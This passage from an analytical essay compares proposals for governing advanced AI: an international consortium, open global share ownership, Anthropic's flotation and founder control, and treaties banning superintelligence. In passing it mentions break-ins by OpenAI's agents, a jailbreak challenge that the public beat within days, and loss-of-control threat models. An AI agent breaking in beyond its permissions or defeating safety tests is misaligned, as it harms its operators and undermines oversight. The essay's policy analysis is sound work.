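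American companies would also have to cooperate. When Intelsat began, the American government owned every rocket that could launch a satellite for it, but companies own almost all the AI chips. Companies that did not win the development contract would lose the right to train their own most capable models. Their shares in the consortium would give them profits but no vote, so they would probably resist the plan in Congress.

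The eight other founders have better reasons to join. They would receive profits, data centres on their own territory and votes on major decisions, while an American project could cut them off completely. But MacAskill leaves Taiwan, their strongest bargaining partner, out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. He would let Taiwan invest later as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in return for its factories. Taiwan would take a large risk for a treaty that gave it no special vote.

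China could join later. It would gain the right to buy frontier chips, which would be valuable because American controls now limit what it can buy. If it bought every available share, at a cost of over $250 billion for a $1 trillion project, it would hold about 24% of the votes, too few to block a decision that all the founders supported. It would also have to stop training its own frontier models, a demand similar to one the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

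The draft unexpectedly protects China, because members can exclude a willing applicant only by a two-thirds vote. Once other countries had bought enough shares, the United States could not keep China out without help from its allies. An American negotiator would probably notice this and insist on changing it.

### Everyone else

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, 9% of humanity, and their governments would hold 67% of the equity. MacAskill accepts in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that most people would be under-represented. He defends the division as perhaps the best available, assuming that no such project can succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence.

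He and Hadshar also give reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a global vote. Moving from rule by one person to a government representing 100 million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part.

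The calculation is a reasonable measure of how many moral views a government takes into account, since additional people often share views that others already hold. It is a poor measure of fairness, because it treats the exclusion of more than 7 billion people as a minor loss. The survey is a better argument against giving every government an equal vote, but people who tell a pollster they like strong leaders have not agreed to let foreigners rule them.

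The reserved shares would give these people some income. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, India would receive roughly $6 per person and Azerbaijan about $31. Azerbaijan would receive more per person because half of the reserve is divided equally among countries. The American government would receive more than $1,500 per American, partly as a return on its investment. The Azerbaijani girl in Bostrom and colleagues' example would get her share, but her government would have no seat from which to object to the risk.

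### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill cautiously favours an international project over the alternatives he considers realistic, though Forethought's earlier note on Western projects leaned against centralising. He worries that a consortium would be an unfamiliar form of government, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He says that many details of his design are surely wrong, and he does not currently plan to develop it further.

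In a footnote, he gives two reasons for having become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. Since he published the note in January 2026, the break-ins by OpenAI's agents have made the second reason look weaker. The faster AI research that Amodei reported in September casts some doubt on the first, but nobody knows how far the acceleration will go.

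Much of the case for the consortium depends on whether an intelligence explosion would give the first project power over everyone else. If it would, even a flawed system of shared votes is better than leaving that power with one government. If progress stays slow enough for several projects to remain close together, none is likely to become a world government, and a treaty that shut down all but one would create the concentration of power that MacAskill wants to control.

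## Companies open to shareholders everywhere

MacAskill's consortium would let companies and individuals share the profits but give votes only to governments. Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let almost anyone buy shares that carry both. Companies owned by people and institutions around the world would develop AGI, and the host government would regulate the companies without taking them over. Bostrom describes this as close to the status quo and offers it for comparison with other designs, though he is not very confident that it is the best one. He means it for the years before full superintelligence, after which people may need entirely different institutions.

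### What the model would change

The companies would encourage foreigners to buy shares and strengthen their own governance, for example with boards that meet more often and have the means to investigate. The host government, probably the American one, would set safety rules and could stop a company's work on more advanced models until the company met those rules. The government would also promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or make foreigners sell their shares. Countries could add treaties later if they agreed on them.

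Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has 1,000, and all three pay a share of the profits. Anyone in the world could buy Class A. Only citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI could buy the other two, and founders might receive Class C. If a company issued a billion Class A shares and a million Class C shares, Class C owners would get 0.1% of the profits and hold half the votes.

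Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rivals of the United States, could buy shares up to a limit, which Bostrom suggests might be 20% for any one country. The limit would have to apply to votes as well as shares, because a country could otherwise control the company with a tiny holding of Class C shares.

The model comes in two versions. In the one-company version, OGI-1, the government helps one company gain a large lead. It might subsidize the company, keep advanced chips from its competitors, and waive antitrust law to let the company buy those competitors. In the many-company version, OGI-N, the government does none of this, and the industry looks much as it does today. Bostrom does not choose between them. He thinks several companies are better if AGI resembles earlier technologies, and one is better if the leader may need to stop and work on safety without a competitor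 close behind. OGI-1 has most of the advantages and dangers of any other merger, although its owner and regulator would be separate.

### Why rely on shareholders

American courts have protected property for more than two centuries, and Bostrom trusts that record more than a new treaty. The Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it. Treaties are easier to break, because Congress can override one with a later law, leaving the other countries no remedy in American courts. Less formal agreements are weaker still. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after it ended. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

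Property law has failed too, mostly in emergencies. Bostrom mentions the gold clauses that the US government cancelled during the Depression, the property that Japanese Americans lost when they were interned, and the laws that let a president freeze foreigners' assets in a crisis. Compensation may also come late, or be no substitute for what the owner lost. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million for land the United States had seized a century earlier. They have never accepted the money, because they want the land. A government that had bought shares to gain some influence over superintelligence might also consider money no substitute for that influence.

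Another reason to allow foreign shareholders is that governments would have less cause to sabotage the project if their own investors shared in its success. In the earlier example of an attack on a national project, a rival that stood to lose 100 would attack if doing so cost it less than 20. If its shares reduced the loss to 80, it would attack only if the cost were below 16. The improvement is modest because dividends do not compensate a state for being in another state's power.

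Share ownership should also protect the company at home, because rich and influential Americans with shares would have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Multinational companies use the same method when they build something expensive in a country with unreliable courts, by inviting prominent local families to invest.

The model's greatest practical advantage is speed, because it needs no treaty or public money and the companies already exist. Their leaders and investors would also resist it less than they would resist a national or international project that replaced them.

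### Is share ownership fairer than a national project?

A national project would exclude everyone outside the nation, even though it might seem more democratic than a company. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything.

To calculate it, one puts people in order from poorest to richest and plots how much of the total the poorest 10% own together, then the poorest 20%, and so on up to 100%. If *B* is the area under this curve, the Gini coefficient is

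*G* = 1 − 2*B*.

With perfect equality the curve is a straight diagonal, so *B* = 0.5 and *G* = 0.

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned all of a national project in equal shares, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and rise in a straight line to 1 over the rest. The area under it would be a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* = 0.021 and *G* = 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

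The world's Gini coefficient for wealth of all kinds is about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for instance, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but about 35% of wealth. Bostrom therefore guesses that the coefficient for world share ownership is 0.90–0.92, which would make ownership slightly more equal than in a project owned by Americans alone. He expects the real difference to be larger, because several governments would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens, and competing companies would pass some of the gains to customers.

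The result depends heavily on how many people own shares at all. If a fraction *h* of humanity owns some, counting pension funds, and *G<sub>h</sub>* is the Gini coefficient among those owners, then for the whole world

*G* = 1 − *h*(1 − *G<sub>h</sub>*).

Suppose *G<sub>h</sub>* is 0.8, an invented but plausible figure. For the worldwide coefficient to be 0.91, 45% of humanity would have to own shares. If only 20% did, it would be 0.96, the same as for the national project. The comparison is therefore too close to show which design is fairer, though shareholders would certainly live in more countries.

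Share ownership is also better evidence of who benefits financially than of who has power. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers usually cast the votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom likens fund managers to elected representatives, since savers choose where to put their money. But savers mostly choose an index fund because it is cheap, and few would know how its manager had voted on the safety of a training run.

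People with no savings would have no shares and no votes. Bostrom admits this but suggests that the realistic alternative, an American national project, would give poor people abroad even less. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for them, but at the price of Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, 1% of that one company would have cost $15 billion. MacAskill's consortium would be more generous, because it would reserve a tenth of its shares for countries in good standing, which would get them free.

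Bostrom doubts that anyone should count on superintelligence making humanity so rich that share ownership wouldn't matter. He calculates that if one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive today could have ten solar systems. But people also care about their position relative to others, and a government that feared falling behind would find owning shares more reassuring than a stranger's future generosity.

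### How it compares with the other designs

A national project needs only the government's approval. Under Bostrom's model, both the company and the host government would have to approve, so either could stop a system it considered too dangerous. He also thinks a company is less likely than a project run by security agencies to help someone seize power, because it is more open to public view. The two vetoes help most when the company and the government want different things, and would do little if both were determined to beat China.

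Bostrom thinks an international laboratory like CERN could be fairer than a national project and easier for the great powers to accept. But governments would have to pay for it, and it might be too slow to compete. Its staff would come from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, which would make spying hard to prevent. It also wouldn't end the race unless governments banned their own projects and companies. If they were ever willing to do that, Bostrom suggests, they might be willing to do it for an American company in which they owned shares. He admits that they might not, and the Soviet refusal of the 1946 plan suggests that governments would be even less willing to accept a foreign company than an international authority.

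A consortium like Intelsat is closer to his model, because its members also received profits and votes in return for money. The main difference is that he would let private individuals and companies invest, so governments would not have to provide all the capital. He says foreign governments might still prefer the consortium, because they may see an official partnership as more legitimate than a foreign business, and because a treaty could exempt the consortium's profits from the US tax that an American company would pay. At the current federal rate of 21%, the US government would collect up to $210 billion of every $1 trillion in the company's profit before foreign owners received anything.

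### Objections and replies

When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that companies often benefit the people who run them more than their owners, so the builders of a superintelligence might make it favour themselves over shareholders. The reader also feared that the pursuit of profit would corrupt an AI company, as it had tobacco and oil companies. Bostrom replied that officials and the heads of charities abuse their positions too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. He added that his model lets governments forbid harmful ways of making money.

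This reply is fair for dishonest leaders, who can turn up anywhere, but weaker for honest ones, because a company with competitors loses customers when it delays a product for more testing. A company can register as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit, but it would still have competitors.

The researcher Wei Dai objected instead to who would get rich. Dai declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk from AI, and thinks the model would reward founders and early investors who made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that they had followed the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against taking their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on enormous fortunes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. Such a tax would let the founders and investors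 keep most of their windfall, so anyone who shares Dai's view has little reason to be satisfied.

The host government's power is a more serious difficulty for the model. A government that can stop a dangerous training run can also cut off foreign customers or take the company over. The US government already controls much of what private American defence contractors do, and it can limit their foreign investors' stakes, votes and access to information. Bostrom also expects regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so officials might have to work inside the company, which would help with safety but make it easier for the government to interfere. He suggests reassuring investors with official pledges, treaties, data centres in several countries and even keys that would let a group of states shut those data centres down.

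Shares alone would give foreign owners little protection. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models in June 2026, a foreign shareholder would have lost access to them along with everyone else.

Protecting a company from governments can also make it easier to steal from. Bostrom would place data centres, and perhaps copies of the model weights, outside the United States so that the government could not seize everything at once, but each new site gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. A listed company must also disclose more about its business, which Bostrom gives as one reason AI companies had stayed private. Owning shares does not give anyone access to the company's facilities, though, and a company could have owners in 100 countries without employing people from all of them.

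Rivals would still have strong reasons to build their own AI. Bostrom accepts that the chance to invest would not stop them, especially since the United States might refuse to export its best systems even to countries that owned shares. He expects only that they would hurry a little less. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could help. With a gap of 0.2 between two teams, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 50%. Bostrom can imagine rivals giving up altogether if an American company were far ahead and everybody saw that racing would probably end in catastrophe. In that case, though, agreement about the danger would do far more to stop them than the shares.

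Another reader pointed out that foreign investors have much weaker protection in China, the next most likely home for a leading company. Bostrom replied that this makes the model less likely to work there, but no less desirable. It does mean that the model would mostly reassure Chinese investors, who might rely on American courts, since Americans could not rely on Chinese ones.

### Anthropic's flotation

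In November 2026 Anthropic became the first company devoted mainly to frontier AI to sell shares to the public. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company sold 956.4 million shares and its seven founders sold 23.6 million, all at $83 a share. These sales raised $81.3 billion, and Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027.

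At that price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. The public sale therefore covered about 5.4% of the company, or 7.2% with the private sale. To reach Bostrom's 20% ceiling, a country would have needed $300 billion, nearly three times as much as Anthropic raised, and would have owned part of only one of several competitors.

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic planned to give small investors up to 20% of its offering, compared with 5–10% in most large American flotations. Even the full 20% would have been only about 1.1% of the company. Small investors could apply in the United States and 14 other countries. Infobae's *Anthropic permitirá a pequeños inversores de Estados Unidos y otros 14 países* (2026) lists the 14 as Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and nine members of the European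 Economic Area. About 860 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity, live in the 15 countries. Some brokers also required a minimum level of wealth. Fidelity, for example, asked for at least $25,000 in assets.

People elsewhere mostly had to wait until trading began. Indians could not apply for shares but could buy them on the Nasdaq afterwards, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*. Large institutions could usually apply through banks wherever they were. But Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong could not take part, partly because of American rules on the arms trade. When the rocket company SpaceX went public in June, its banks excluded the same investors, who could buy shares once trading began. One Chinese technology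 founder's family office tried to order Anthropic shares through a trust in the British Virgin Islands. The sale therefore shut out investors from China, the country whose participation would matter most for Bostrom's argument about rivals.

### What the votes are worth

The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Dario Amodei's holding after the sale at 241.9 million shares, or 3.2% of Class A, so there must be about 7.6 billion Class A shares. The 980 million that Anthropic and its founders sold to the public are about 13% of Class A but 5.4% of the whole company, because many other shares, including shares held by Google and Amazon, have no ordinary votes.

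Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the votes on most questions, which gives the new owners about 6.5%. The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, which the seven founders control through a company of their own. That share has as many votes as about 7.6 billion ordinary shares, whereas the most powerful share in Bostrom's illustration has 1,000 votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A buyers cannot change the result of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

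The founders can keep control of the company while owning very little of it. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each may sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the flotation without losing that vote. If all seven did so, they would keep a majority of the votes with less than 0.2% of the shares. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that the Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The Class F share would disappear only if too few founders remained. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition begins once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row.

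This changes the comparison of inequality. If people around the world held the other 49.9% of the votes with a Gini coefficient of 0.91, the middle of Bostrom's range, the coefficient for all the votes would be about 0.955 (1 − 0.499 × 0.09, since seven founders are a negligible part of humanity). That is practically the same as for a project owned equally by every American. Even this figure understates the inequality of power, because people who can always be outvoted have less power than their number of votes suggests.

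Founder control gives Anthropic an answer to the objection about shareholder pressure, because its directors can accept lower profits for the sake of safety without fearing that investors will replace them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company's warning in the filing that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests.

But commercial pressure comes from spending commitments and rivals as well as from shareholders. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power, at $900.9 billion. About half falls due by the end of 2030, which is more than $100 billion a year for a company that took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Amodei has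 asked Congress for a speed limit to prevent the full version of that process. The two positions are consistent if only a common rule can slow everyone down, but they show that the founders' majority gives them little freedom without such a rule.

| Part of Bostrom's model | Anthropic after the flotation |
|---|---|
| Owners all over the world | Partly there: most people can buy shares on the Nasdaq, but the sale excluded Chinese institutions |
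| Votes for those owners | Too few to win, because the founders always have a majority |
| Charitable owners | A fund for public benefit has just under 5% of the shares but does not vote |
| Stronger corporate governance | Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a separate trust elects most of the board |
| Government safety rules | Early access for federal testers and a voluntary accord, with no limit on training |
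| Protection from expropriation | Little beyond the ordinary protection of the Constitution |

Anthropic could fill some of these gaps by itself, for example by letting the founders' majority shrink as people in more countries bought shares. That would give foreigners a reason to see the company as partly theirs, but it would also give investors who cared only about profit more power over safety. Bostrom's separate share classes would partly solve this problem, since a company could sell the shares with the strongest voting rights only to charities, public funds and governments that had accepted strict safety rules. The US government would have to allow such sales to foreigners, and its arms-trade rules reportedly helped keep Chinese investors out of a sale that offered them no real control.

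## Prohibition first, a joint project later

National projects, consortiums and open companies all let somebody keep building more capable AI. Advocates of prohibition think nobody should until researchers know how to make a superintelligence safe. Under a prohibition, the choice between one project and many would arise only once the halt ended.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for such a ban. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty with 15 articles to put a ban into effect, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would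 probably kill everyone.

### Why stop altogether

Their main argument, which applies to every other design, is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so putting a regulator or an international laboratory in charge would not remove the central danger. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, far higher than the risk governments accept from nuclear power.

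Andrea Miotti co-wrote the 2023 plan for a multinational consortium and now runs the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writing that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is too strong if safety researchers make good use of the extra time, as they do in Gan's model. But if alignment takes decades, the extra year or two that Amodei wants will not be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer an agreement that can last for decades, since governments could still end it early if the problem turned out to be easier.

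They also think a halt has to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### Two countries in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and every decision would need the consent of both. They could admit others later. The council would start small because it may have to change the rules quickly and because these two countries have most of the chips and researchers.

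A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the council would appoint for four years and could dismiss. In an emergency the director-general could immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not have to sign. It could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

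Both powers would stop at the same time, which would avoid part of the dispute over who should act first that defeated the 1946 plan. But the United States would still give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

### What countries could still train

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

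| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Nobody may start it, apart from approved exceptions such as medical AI |
| New model, 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| New model, under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| More training for a model that predates the treaty, over 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Nobody may start it |

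The upper limit on training compute is the same as in the 2023 consortium plan and a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's treaty. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used three times this proposal's limit. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Small clusters could stay outside the system because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

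Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. One way to do this is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs much more communication between chips than running a model does. If the inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. New chips are easier to track, since one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced ones and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

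The draft would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, as well as funding, publishing or teaching such research. Scher and colleagues call this ban regrettable but necessary. Inspectors would interview researchers and work inside former AI companies. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of the people who matter most.

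Members would first impose sanctions on violators. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb their facilities, including those of countries that never signed, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first.

These rules would bind small countries more tightly than the two founders. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. To hold the other to the rules, each would have to rely on its own spies, on informants promised asylum abroad, and on the threat of an attack. Between two nuclear powers, that threat has the same weaknesses as the sabotage meant to deter a national project.

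### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions: years of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that would proceed cautiously. The joint project would therefore come at the end of the halt. But the treaty text contains none of these conditions and no end date, and only the council can amend it.

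In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed how treaties on subjects such as nuclear arms, warships and the climate end, and found that none specifies what must be achieved first. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke uses four criteria to grade possible conditions for easing the limits: whether meeting the condition would show that the danger had passed (accuracy), whether everyone could tell that it had been met (verifiability), how much sovereignty governments would keep, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

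| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

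A global project would be easy to verify, but its existence would not show that anyone had solved alignment. It would let governments move money from competition to safety, but it would still have to decide when to make AI more capable. Finke adds that it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become more powerful than any one of its members. Governments might never want to create one, and then the condition would never be met. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

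Progress in safety is a more accurate condition for lifting the limits, but it is harder to measure. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. No tester found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the private test would have lifted the limits too soon.

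Finke therefore recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose detailed conditions. If governments could not agree on them by then, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre.

The two plans differ most in what happens if governments disagree. In Finke's plan, the halt ends unless governments agree to extend it, so one that wanted to race could reject every condition and wait for the halt to expire. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the halt continues unless the United States and China both want to change it, so either could block a safe project because it disliked the terms. The second rule is safer while alignment remains unsolved, but governments would find the first much easier to agree to.

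### When stopping is in a country's interest

Critics of a moratorium usually argue that each country gains by racing, no matter what the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* tests this with a model in which two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that nobody can control its superintelligence. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely.

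A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be larger than 1, because extinction may be far worse than victory is good. If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>) × *L* − 1.

Here *L* is its chance of losing if both make the same choice, *e* is about 2.718, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

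Suppose the rivals are equal, so *L* = 0.5, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ = 0.1. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.59. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If *C* = 2, its payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **It races** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state would rather pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. This is an assurance game, and AI companies may be playing one too. If *C* were below 1.59, both states would race. If it were above 8.86, either state would pause even if its rival raced.

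A gap between the rivals makes a joint halt harder. If one leads by 0.2 and *C* is still 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. The laggard would join the halt only if *C* were at least 3.56. If the loser kept 30% of the benefits, that threshold would fall to 2.19. A credible promise of a share in a later joint project could therefore help persuade China to join a halt now.

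But the model's "pause" is much milder than a prohibition. In the model, one side still builds superintelligence and wins, and its precautions work perfectly. Under the draft treaty, nobody would win for years, and nobody yet knows which precautions would work. The model also assumes that both states see the danger the same way. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control comes mainly from events in 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

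### Two bills and a dialogue

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban superintelligence in Britain, let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" to it, and commit Britain to seeking a worldwide ban. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading the authorities. Officials could rarely be sure that a system met this definition before somebody had built it, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how they used their power over precursors.

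*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. It was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, because bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

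In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a broader proposal that would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI research until the country had safety rules. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reported that Sanders's office expected to introduce it within weeks, but that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass a bill that contradicted White House policy.

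Any worldwide ban depends on the United States and China, which have at least begun to talk. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His reason was the American lead, which he put at a year or more, about twice most estimates. In the model, a leader has the least to lose by pausing, so his refusal suggests that he thinks racing is much less dangerous than the model assumes.

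Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models, among other things, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent said the United States will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither the agreement on military decisions nor the promise to keep restricting chip sales limits what anyone may train.

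The talks do resemble the start of the six-stage path that Scher and colleagues sketch, and the two governments have taken some of its earliest and easiest steps. The path begins with joint declarations and secure channels between officials, followed by negotiations on training limits, the treaty, years of work on alignment and other problems, and finally superintelligence.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

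The most obvious objection is that somebody would cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect great difficulty finding any with fewer than 100. Under their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the upper limit in 12 days. But a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2026, would take the same chips 32 years. Small violations would be hard to catch, but a secret project to overtake the present frontier would need far more hardware.

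Better algorithms would gradually remove that margin. After three more years of progress at the usual rate of about threefold a year, the hidden chips could match today's largest run in about 14 months. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, so the treaty needs it even though it is the most intrusive part. In the United States, courts might strike down the ban. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may keep privately produced knowledge secret.

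Existing AI may now be a more serious problem for a prohibition than human researchers are. The draft lets people keep using old models because, in August 2025, these did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Amodei says AI has already begun to speed up that work, so governments that signed a treaty now would have to monitor what people ask their models to do, which is harder than checking training and much worse for privacy. They could not fully control the use of models whose weights are already public.

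### The cost of waiting

A halt would also delay whatever good a superintelligence might do. The draft reduces this loss by permitting current models and specialised AI for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the world would still go without more capable general systems, perhaps for decades.

Suppose a ten-year halt lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. Counting only people now alive, it would save about 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the halt would lead to more deaths than it prevented if superintelligence would have prevented over two-thirds of those deaths from the start. That assumption is extremely optimistic, and extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Still, a 10% risk isn't enough by itself to justify a very long halt. The halt must also reduce that risk substantially, which depends on whether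 alignment research can make progress without more capable models to study. The lessons Amodei expects from current models may not last for decades.

### Power over the exit

Critics also fear that a treaty with a register of chips, inspectors in data centres and surveillance of researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good answer to someone who prefers an unregulated race, but a less convincing one to MacAskill, whose consortium would at least give smaller countries some votes.

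Under the draft treaty, two governments that represent about a fifth of humanity would make the rules for everyone. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. The council might also be able to remotely switch off chips in any member country.

This power would matter most when the halt ended. Finke assumes that the limits would still apply to everyone outside the global project, so the system built to prevent superintelligence would then protect the project's monopoly on it. The United States and China could demand most of the votes and profits in return for letting the project begin. Writing the project's voting rules into the original treaty would limit their bargaining power, but governments would then have to settle who controls superintelligence before they could agree to stop building it.

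## Whether the promises would hold once the project is powerful

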